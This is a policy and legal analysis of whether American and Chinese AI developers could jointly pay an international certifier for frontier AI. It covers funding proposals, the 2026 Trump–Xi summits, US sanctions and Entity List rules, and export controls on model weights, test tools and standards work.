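# Whether US and Chinese AI firms could jointly pay a shared international certifier

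## What a shared certifier would be, and where Washington and Beijing stand

A certifier here means a body that examines AI developers or their models against a standard and states whether they meet it. No international certifier exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Companies and researchers have proposed several, and those who discuss funding mostly suggest that developers pay. But the leading developers are based in two rival states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, while Moonshot is Chinese. Claims Journal reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model rivalled more expensive OpenAI and Anthropic systems on its release in July 2026. A shared certifier would have to take money from companies in both countries and inspect them.

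Such a body could be funded by certification fees, which developers pay for an examination or for holding a certificate. It could also receive assessed contributions, which member states must pay to an international organisation under an agreed scale, or voluntary contributions from states, firms and foundations, often for a stated purpose. The choice matters because a fee makes the developer the certifier's customer, whereas an assessed contribution does not involve the developer.

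Two bodies of law, export controls and sanctions, come up repeatedly in this report. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or parties, or for certain uses. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular parties. The strictest American kind, blocking sanctions, freeze a party's property and forbid US persons (broadly, US citizens, residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) from dealing with that party. A certifier's examination involves technical knowledge, which export controls can cover, so paying the fee may be lawful even when the examination is not.

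*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a standards body writes the requirements, certification bodies audit firms against them, and an accreditation body audits the certification bodies. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly sourced wood, works this way. More than forty organisations certify against its standards, and a single accreditation body oversees them all. Under this arrangement, an American and a Chinese AI developer could hold the same certificate while paying different certifiers. Shipping, aviation and nuclear energy, by contrast, each have one international organisation that both develops standards and does at least part of the auditing.

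### Who has proposed a certifier, and who would pay

Trager and colleagues wanted states to create an International AI Organization that would certify state jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. It would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could withhold exports such as specialised chips from those jurisdictions. The proposal follows civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits each state's aviation oversight and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

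Inspectors who looked closely enough at the most advanced firms to judge their safety would probably learn how those firms build their systems, and Trager and colleagues thought that knowledge was likely to spread. They also warned that some countries might use monitoring to learn about their rivals' leading firms. So they left the inspection of frontier developers to each developer's home government, the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The international body would inspect firms directly only when the state with jurisdiction over them asked, a service meant mainly for smaller or less developed countries.

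The 2023 proposal gives little detail about funding. Trager and colleagues wrote that a group of aligned states "could invest in" creating the organisation, and their list of the regime's elements includes no fee for developers. If governments had followed this design, OpenAI and Moonshot would each answer to a domestic regulator, and there would be little need to consider a joint payment.

On 13 May 2026, hours before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began a summit in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States and including China as a member. He thought Washington could use its lead in AI to bring this about. The summary in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) covers leadership and membership but does not mention who would pay.

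Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international AI forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others to set standards and analyse capabilities and risks. To encourage nations and companies to join, the forum would make the technology available to those that "participate and follow the rules". Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, as evidence that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. In SiliconANGLE's account, he does not say who would fund the forum or name China as a member, though the precedent seems to leave room for Chinese membership.

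On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, is funded by the industry and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. Industry would fund the staff and computing power, Claims Journal reported, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped to develop a similar proposal inside the administration, but how the proposed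 agency would be funded remained unclear.

Hassabis's body would be an American institution. Neither account includes Chinese developers as members or payers, although a rule requiring testing for US deployment would presumably apply to Chinese models offered there.

Nguyen and colleagues think the FINRA form is workable but distrust its funding. The closest analogy they find is the credit-rating industry, where issuers paid for the ratings of their own securities, and the damage to public trust became clear in 2008. FINRA has a board on which public governors outnumber industry representatives, but conflicts of interest among the public members can still pull the board away from public priorities over time. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore use only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, under multi-year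 commitments that tie funding to model access so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding decide international standards. Beijing would have at least as much reason to hesitate.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most detailed payment scheme. An independent verification organisation is a licensed expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria, so it is effectively a certifier. Kalkar and colleagues also start from the credit-rating failure, where a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. They conclude that developers should pay for verification but not choose their evaluator.

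Under the proposed scheme, a statute would require companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, scaled to the likely workload and the complexity of the assessment. A fund administrator would collect the fees, select a qualified evaluator, assign the work and pay for it. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. Some of the money would go into a protected reserve for retesting and incident response, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

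Most of these parts already exist in other fields. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is funded by mandatory fees from those companies and from broker-dealers. Since 1992, drug manufacturers have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The International Accord is a voluntary example, in which clothing brands pay on a sliding scale for a workplace safety programme. Kalkar and colleagues point out that its weakness is that it depends on brands choosing to sign.

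The fee would also recur. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to cover one version of a system in a defined use, so an updated model would need a fresh review. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than one model at one point in time. Either approach would create an ongoing financial relationship between the developer and the certifier, which a government would have repeated chances to interrupt.

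The pooled fund is attractive domestically because a legislature can compel developers to pay. It would be hard to extend abroad because no legislature has that power over both American and Chinese developers. Kalkar and colleagues survey American state and federal legislation, and their funding scheme does not include Chinese developers. The other proposals in which developers would clearly pay involve American institutions. Lehane proposed giving China a seat but did not state where the money would come from. China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

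### What the two governments have agreed

The first of Trump and Xi's three meetings in 2026 was the Beijing summit in May, and the second was Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Expectations for AI were low. On the 24th Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi nonetheless used the visit to urge safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

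The visit did produce agreements to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a bilateral channel for communication about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the two together as one of eight outcomes, and the White House published a nearly identical text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the differences are small. The US version uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November.

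Both texts give the dialogue the task of exchanging views on risks and benefits, which is some way short of agreeing on a standard, let alone letting a third party inspect anyone against it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. Analysts still saw some value in the summit because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

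The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and should ensure that the technology always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI and would not allow it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

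On the same day, however, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treats this as an agreement, but also reports Trump's admission that the two men did not discuss what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither guardrails nor a session of the dialogue promised for November. A certifier needs a standard to certify against, and the closest the leaders have come to one is "minimum guardrails", a phrase they have not yet defined. The wider technology dispute had not eased either, since Washington had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier.

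None of this rules out a shared certifier. Trump objected to regulation, and a body that firms paid under contract would not have to be a regulator. Xi's call for coordination is broad enough to cover a certifier, though it could equally refer to a telephone hotline. But neither leader has endorsed such a body, and no existing agreement between the two governments authorizes developers to pay one.

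### The White House accord

Paid outside examination of AI developers has progressed further within the United States. On 29 September, days after Xi's visit, Trump and six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

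The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, although the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

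The accord helps the case for a shared certifier by showing that the administration accepts, and even asks for, outside scrutiny that developers pay for. But it has each company hire its own auditor, an arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues criticise as self-regulation, and it gives American developers a domestic supplier before any international one exists. Kalkar and colleagues also describe an Illinois statute that will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Unless American authorities accepted an international certificate in place of a domestic audit, an American developer that joined a shared certifier would pay for two examinations.

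### Four questions for anyone arranging a payment

Arranging such a payment, or judging whether one could work, requires answering four questions. They come in this order because a "no" to one usually makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. May the money move? Sanctions and payment rules in both countries determine whether a developer can lawfully pay the certifier, and the answer can depend on who else belongs to the body or works for it.
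2. May the certifier do the technical work? Examining a model can mean passing controlled knowledge between developers, staff and countries, and a lawful fee does not make that exchange lawful.
3. Will both governments allow it? A home government can obstruct an arrangement that breaks no existing rule, and it can also press its own firms to join or to leave.
4. Will other states accept it? The certificate's value depends largely on recognition, meaning a government's acceptance of a certificate as meeting its own legal requirements.

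## Checking whether the fee is lawful under American rules

American law does not forbid a company to pay a Chinese organisation for a service, or to be paid by a Chinese company for one. China, unlike Iran or North Korea, is not under a general American embargo. Whether a certification fee is lawful therefore depends on whether the parties or their owners appear on a government list. Four lists matter for AI developers: two at Treasury, one at Commerce and one at the Pentagon. Only one of them stops a payment outright, though journalists tend to call any of them a "blacklist".

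### What each list does to a payment

The list that bars payments is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, which Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses to impose blocking sanctions. These sanctions prohibit accepting a fee from a listed party as well as paying one. An American certifier that received a fee from a blocked developer could not simply return it. Whoever held the money would have to place it in a frozen account and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

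Under guidance that OFAC published in August 2014, blocking sanctions also cover unlisted companies if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of them, directly or indirectly. If one blocked shareholder held 30 percent of a developer and another held 25 percent, US persons would have to treat the developer as blocked too. The rule does not cover a company that a blocked party controls through a smaller stake, although OFAC advises caution in such cases.

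The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports and does not directly restrict payments. According to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, American companies may still deal with a listed party, including by buying goods from it, and listing does not in itself prohibit wire transfers. But the bureau considers any transaction with a listed party a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for further checks. Anyone who finances or otherwise services an item commits a violation if they know that it has been exported unlawfully or is about to be.

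Under the rule on financing, whether the fee is lawful depends on the work it pays for. If a certifier sends a listed developer testing software without the required export licence, the developer's fee pays for an unlawful export, and a bank that knowingly processes the fee also breaks the law. The same fee would be lawful if the certifier had transferred nothing that needed a licence.

Treasury's other list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, restricts only dealings in securities. Under an executive order of June 2021, US persons may not buy or sell the listed companies' publicly traded shares or bonds. A certification fee is not a security, so a listed developer could pay one to an American certifier. The certifier could not hold the developer's shares in its reserve fund. The 50 percent rule does not apply to this list, so the restriction applies to a subsidiary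 only if Treasury names it.

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is called the Section 1260H list, after a section of a defence act for 2021. That section only requires the Pentagon to publish the names, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Mondaq's legal commentary *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026) counts 188 companies on the latest version and notes that being listed is not comparable to blocking sanctions. The list mainly affects Pentagon purchasing. From 2027 the limits should also cover listed companies' products that reach the Pentagon through other suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). None of these limits applies to a fee that a listed developer pays to a certifier.

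A company on the Pentagon's list could still be added to a more restrictive one, Treasury's securities list. A recent statute requires the President to report to Congress every two years on whether any company on the Pentagon's list qualifies for Treasury's, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The new restriction would apply to the company's shares and bonds, not to its certification fee.

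### Where the main Chinese developers stand

The table shows the status of eight Chinese developers in December 2026. Official notices support the Pentagon column and the Entity List entry for Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai. DeepSeek's Entity List entry is based on news reports. Entries marked "none known" lack official confirmation, so anyone arranging a payment should search the Treasury and Commerce lists on the day of payment.

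| Developer | Commerce: Entity List | Treasury: blocking list | Treasury: securities list | Pentagon: Section 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not listed as of June 2026, though a committee had approved it | None known | None known | Not named |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed since January 2025 | None known | None known | Not named |
| Moonshot | None known | None known | None known | Not named |
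| MiniMax | None known | None known | None known | Not named |
| Alibaba | None known | None known | None known | Named; has sued for removal |
| Tencent | None known | None known | None known | Named |
| Baidu | None known | None known | None known | Named |
| ByteDance | None known | None known | None known | Not named |

Commerce listed Zhipu and nine related companies because, according to the Federal Register (2025), they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Exporters need a licence to send them any item that American export rules cover, and officials review applications under a presumption of denial. The original entry gives "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as other names for the main company but not the brand name Z.ai, so a certifier that checked only the name on an invoice could miss the match.

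The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in June, gives the reasons for each company's designation. It describes Alibaba and Baidu as affiliated with China's industry ministry and, indirectly, with the commission that oversees state-owned companies, and Tencent as indirectly affiliated with the Chinese military. Alibaba sued in June to have its name removed from the list, according to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026).

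DeepSeek's position is the least settled. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a June 2026 Reuters report. A senior State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Most of the companies have not been publicly named, so they could include other developers in the table.

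Beijing's spokesman answered the report by urging Washington to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also quoted a Chinese professor who called the delay, if true, a positive signal for relations. The delay means that DeepSeek can pay a certifier as an unlisted company for now, but there is little assurance that it will still be able to next year.

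A listing can take effect on the day Commerce publishes it, as Zhipu's did, and the law exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment. The committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, and the restrictions continue while it considers a request for removal. A certifier that signed a three-year contract with DeepSeek would therefore want the right to suspend its work and settle the unused part of the fee if Commerce listed the company.

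Commerce continued to use the list despite the pause. In June the list had gone without an update since October 2025, the longest gap in ten years, according to Ferra.ru's *США отложили внесение китайского ИИ DeepSeek в чёрный список* (2026). In November Commerce added the Singapore company Megaspeed (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026) and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. None of the seven is a developer in the table. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) noted that Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips, but did not find that they had done so. A company can therefore be listed without having broken any rule.

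### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

Large developers often contract through subsidiaries, and the Entity List does not currently cover a listed company's subsidiaries automatically. The Commerce Department's "affiliates rule", which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together owned 50 percent or more. Commerce suspended the rule for a year from 10 November.

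The rule remains suspended until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months and attributed the decision to the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both suspensions seem to depend on how those talks go, so a payment planned for spring 2027 should allow for the rule's return.

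Until then, a legally separate subsidiary of Zhipu that Commerce has not named is outside the Entity List. Paying Zhipu's own fee through that subsidiary would still be risky, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that an affiliate is probably breaking the law if it acts as a front for a listed company in a transaction the company could not carry out itself. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the subsidiary paid for a review of its own product and kept the results rather than forwarding them to Zhipu.

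The status of branch offices is less clear. According to *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the bureau said in 2025 that before the affiliates rule, the list had not covered an office such as a listed Chinese company's Malaysian sales office. Under the current FAQs, every branch is part of the listed company. A certifier would be prudent to assume that a branch shares its parent's status.

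If the rule returned, it would still restrict exports rather than payments. But ArentFox Schiff explain that searching the published lists for a customer's name would no longer be enough, because a company could be restricted through its shareholders even if its own name was not listed. A certifier would need ownership records from every Chinese developer before sending it anything that required a licence.

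### Three possible payments

When a Chinese firm pays an American certifier, every American rule applies directly to the certifier. It must check the firm, the firm's owners and the bank sending the money, since Treasury can sanction any of them. In 2012 Treasury cut China's Bank of Kunlun off from the American financial system over its dealings with Iran.

If a search of the blocking list confirms the table, the certifier could lawfully accept money from all eight developers. However, it might accept Zhipu's fee and then find that it could not lawfully deliver the work, so it would do better to settle the licence question before invoicing Zhipu. The Pentagon listings of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would not affect whether the certifier could lawfully accept their fees.

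**A Chinese firm pays a foreign certifier that American firms also pay.** American law can apply to this payment even if neither the Chinese firm nor the certifier is a US person. International payments in dollars usually pass through a bank in the United States, and a foreign company that causes an American bank to breach sanctions also commits a violation. In 2017 the Singapore company CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million over dollar transfers connected with work in Iran.

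Paying in euros or Swiss francs would normally keep American banks out of the transaction. The certifier's American employees still could not handle a blocked developer's account, because they remain US persons when they work abroad. Entity List restrictions would also still apply, because they apply to an item wherever it goes. A Swiss certifier would need the same licence as an American one to send controlled American software to Zhipu.

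American firms can lawfully share a certifier with a company on the Entity List, but sharing one with a blocked company would be much riskier. Blocking orders typically forbid US persons to provide funds "for the benefit of" a blocked party, and an American developer's fee might count as such funds if it helped pay for the blocked developer's examination. Separate contracts, with each fee covering the payer's own review, would reduce that risk. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would make it harder to show whose money had paid for what, as would a sliding scale under which richer developers subsidised poorer ones.

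**An American firm pays a certifier with Chinese members or staff.** Chinese nationality alone does not make this payment unlawful under any of the four lists. The firm is paying the certifier, and being a member of the certifier does not make a company its owner. If Tencent and Alibaba sat on the certifier's council, their Pentagon listing would not extend to the certifier.

A blocked individual in a senior post would be a bigger problem. OFAC warns US persons not to enter into contracts signed by a blocked person, even when that person signs for an organisation that is not blocked. In 2020 Treasury blocked several Chinese officials over events in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so an American firm would have reason to check any government nominee to the certifier's board. A certifier set up as a company with shareholders would also have to keep blocked persons' combined ownership below the 50 percent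 threshold, a problem that a non-profit association without owners would usually avoid.

The Entity List can also affect staffing. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a current employee of a listed university as subject to the university's restrictions, but treats past employment there only as a red flag. An examiner on loan from Zhipu would therefore be harder to accommodate than one who had resigned from it. Technology controls may restrict what the certifier can show the examiner on loan, but the American firm's fee remains lawful.

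### Why banks may refuse a lawful fee

Banks have reasons to turn down even a lawful payment. OFAC can fine a bank for a sanctions breach it did not know it was committing. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was the greater of $377,700 and twice the transaction's value. A bank that misjudged the parties to a $500,000 fee could therefore be fined up to $1 million, after charging perhaps $50 for the transfer. Investigating a developer's shareholders could easily cost the bank more than that charge.

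Under export rules, a bank that finances an unlawful export is also liable if it knew what it was financing, and ArentFox Schiff describes the standard as covering a party with "reason to know". An Entity List match is a red flag, and a bank that ignored one would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. Yet the bank sees only an invoice for "certification services" and cannot tell whether the examination involved controlled software, so refusing the payment may be the easiest response. Neither sanctions law nor export law requires a bank to process a payment just because it is lawful.

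Alibaba's experience with its lobbyists shows how quickly other service providers can withdraw. A law that took effect around the end of June 2026 barred the Pentagon from working with companies whose lobbyists also represented firms on its China blacklist. All of Alibaba's lobbyists dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). The law put the lobbyists' other clients at risk of losing Pentagon contracts, though it did not forbid them to take Alibaba's money. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* that a federal judge ordered a temporary reprieve in July and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 October.

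The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank would not lose Pentagon business by processing Alibaba's certification fee. The comparison is closer for a certifier that also lobbies in Washington. If it lobbied for Alibaba and the injunction ended, American developers with Pentagon contracts might have to reconsider using it. Keeping certification separate from lobbying would avoid this problem.

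A certifier can make refusal less likely by approaching its bank before the first payment. It could supply the developer's ownership records, a description of what the fee buys, and either an export licence or an explanation of why the work needs none. If an affiliate's status is uncertain, the certifier can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion. Having accounts at more than one bank would also be wise, although several banks may reach the same conclusion about the same customer.

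### Exemptions and licences for international organisations

Treasury exempts some international work from blocking sanctions. In December 2022 it added general licences to many of its sanctions programmes. A general licence allows a class of transactions without individual applications. One covers the official business of the United Nations, including its programmes, funds, specialised agencies and related organisations. It also covers several development banks and the Red Cross bodies. If a UN agency ran the certifier, this licence would probably allow the agency to take a blocked developer's fee under the sanctions programmes that include it, though the wording for each programme would need checking.

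Treasury would have to add a new certifier outside the UN system to the general licence, or grant it a specific licence for named transactions, even if states had created the certifier by treaty. Congress has also exempted "information or informational materials" from most sanctions. That exemption would protect the sale of a published standard but probably not a fee for an examination, because OFAC's rules exclude material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal.

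None of the eight developers is known to be blocked, so the certifier would need these licences only if one were blocked later. The licences also cover only Treasury's restrictions. If a party is both under blocking sanctions and on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires its own export authorisation even where a Treasury licence or exemption covers the transaction. A UN certifier could therefore have Treasury's permission to accept such a developer's money and still need Commerce's permission to send it controlled test software.

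## Checking the technical exchange that the fee pays for

Even if a certifier may lawfully take a developer's money, some of what they exchange during the examination may need an export licence. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. With a few exceptions, they do not cover services as such. Certifying a Chinese company therefore needs no licence in itself, but giving the company software or technology in the process might.

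### What counts as an export

Most AI software and know-how is not on the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of sensitive items. Exporters label items "EAR99" if the export regulations cover them but the list does not include them. An American company can usually send EAR99 software to a Chinese company without a licence, but not to one on the Entity List, such as Zhipu.

Published information falls outside the regulations, no matter who receives it. Information counts as published if the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. Most open-weight models qualify because their developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).

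An American certifier can receive a Chinese developer's model without breaking American export rules, although Chinese law may restrict the developer from sending it. But the American rules apply to almost everything located in the United States, including items that came from abroad. If Zhipu sent unpublished weights to a server in Virginia, sending the same file back would be an export to a company on the US Entity List. The certifier would do better to delete its copy than to return it.

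The Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that no export occurs when foreigners use software remotely on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The same reasoning should cover an American developer that lets a foreign certifier query its model online, and a certifier that lets a Chinese developer run tests hosted on the certifier's own server.

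### What moves during an examination

The table applies these rules to an American certifier that examines a Chinese developer using EAR99 tools. It does not yet account for the exemption for standards work.

| What moves | Direction | Developer not on the Entity List | Developer on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access or weights | To the certifier | No licence to receive them | No licence to receive them; returning unpublished weights needs one |
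| Test tools | To the developer, unless the certifier keeps them | Usually no licence | Licence needed to send unpublished tools |
| Technical questions | Both ways | Usually no licence | Licence needed if a question conveys unpublished technology |
| Findings | To the developer | Usually no licence | Probably none for a bare result; a detailed analysis may need one |
| Advice on fixes | To the developer | Usually no licence | Licence probably needed |

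Advice carries the most risk. A note explaining which training examples to add, and why the existing ones failed, is information for developing a model, so it looks much more like technology than a safety test score does. A developer learns very little about how to build a model from a score of 62 percent.

Tests for dangerous capabilities can raise export-control problems even with an unlisted developer. The Control List includes some tools for creating or delivering "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections, and some technology for producing dangerous pathogens. A certifier that checks whether a model can write working cyberattacks may hold material of this kind, and should determine its export classification before sending any to China. The intrusion controls do allow for reporting a vulnerability to whoever is responsible for fixing it. Separately, US persons need a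 licence to support certain weapons programmes or Chinese military-intelligence bodies, even if they transfer no software or technology.

When the certifier examines an American developer, most of the exports go from the developer to the certifier. For example, if OpenAI sent its weights to a certifier in Geneva, it would be exporting them. It would probably not need a licence for Switzerland, but it would want to know who could access the weights there.

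### The present status of model weights

The Control List briefly had an entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework. Its chip rule of November 2026 formally removed most of the framework, including the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

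According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), the Bureau decided that licence requirements based on destination and use would handle transfers of weights more effectively. Unpublished weights therefore remain under the regulations, presumably as EAR99 in most cases, and an American developer would still need a licence to send them to Zhipu. If the recipient is a certifier in a friendly country, the developer's own security policy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the law.

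### When staff nationality matters

If a certifier in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country under the regulations, even though nothing has left the United States. A similar rule applies abroad, for example when someone in a Swiss office shows American technology to a Chinese colleague.

The Bureau looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An examiner who was born in Beijing and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A Chinese citizen with an American green card does not count as a foreign national under this rule.

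An examiner's Chinese citizenship makes no difference to most of an examination, because EAR99 technology normally needs no licence for China. It matters when an American developer explains technology on the Control List. Suppose an examiner asks Google how its training cluster handles hardware faults, and a full answer would include design details of Google's advanced chips. Google could give that answer to an American examiner but would need a licence to give it to a Chinese examiner in the same room. An examiner who only types prompts and reads the model's replies would rarely receive controlled technology.

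A certifier can deal with this by assigning a few hardware and cybersecurity questions to particular staff. Keeping everyone of Chinese origin off American cases would go much further than export law requires and could break American employment law, which forbids discrimination by national origin.

### The exemption for standards work

The regulations contain an exemption that might cover much of a certifier's work with listed companies. It came about because the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei was helping to write the standards for 5G mobile networks, and American engineers in the same meetings now risked making an unlicensed export whenever they explained a technical proposal. Within days the department issued a temporary licence that let the 5G work continue.

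According to *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), the Bureau acted in June 2020, with the temporary licence due to expire in August. It allowed companies to release some low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates within recognised standards organisations. The rule did not cover other listed companies that attended the same meetings. American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

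A September 2022 rule extended the permission to every company listed under the main Entity List provision. It also replaced the definition of a standards organisation with a definition of standards activity, and added some encryption software and technology. The permission still did not cover the more than 400 parties that the Bureau had added to the list under other provisions since June 2020, and it did not help with military end users or with Russia. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

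The July 2024 rule took a different approach. It placed certain releases outside the regulations altogether, so the recipient's place on the Entity List no longer matters. A release must meet two conditions as well as being for a "standards-related activity":

- The software or technology is EAR99, or is on the Control List only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to a specified group of encryption items.
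- The activity concerns a published standard, or the people carrying it out intend to publish the standard that results.

The Bureau justified the change on national security grounds. It thought giving up American leadership in standards was far more dangerous than letting listed companies see some low-level technology.

#### Does it cover an examination?

The definition covers the "development, adoption, or application of a standard", as well as interpreting and implementing one. It expressly mentions "conformity assessment procedures", the usual term for checking whether a product or company meets a standard. In response to a commenter, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that an outside body working with a published standard, such as a certification authority, can qualify even if it does not belong to the organisation behind the standard.

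Another of the Bureau's replies supports a narrower reading. A commenter wanted the definition of "published" to include technical exchanges during conformity assessment. The Bureau answered that the rules already covered these exchanges "provided it is for the purpose of standards-development activities". On that reading, testing a model to improve a draft standard would qualify, but routine certification might not. The regulation contains no such limit, and its wording should carry more weight than a remark in the accompanying discussion. The broader reading seems better, though a cautious lawyer would want the Bureau to confirm it.

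Keeping test results confidential does not by itself disqualify them from the exemption. The standard has to be public, but the regulation does not require the parties to publish what they exchange while applying it. One commenter described "plugfests", events at which competitors privately test unreleased products against each other and share only what they need to fix a fault. The Bureau agreed with "most" of the comments on the definition but did not say whether it agreed with this one.

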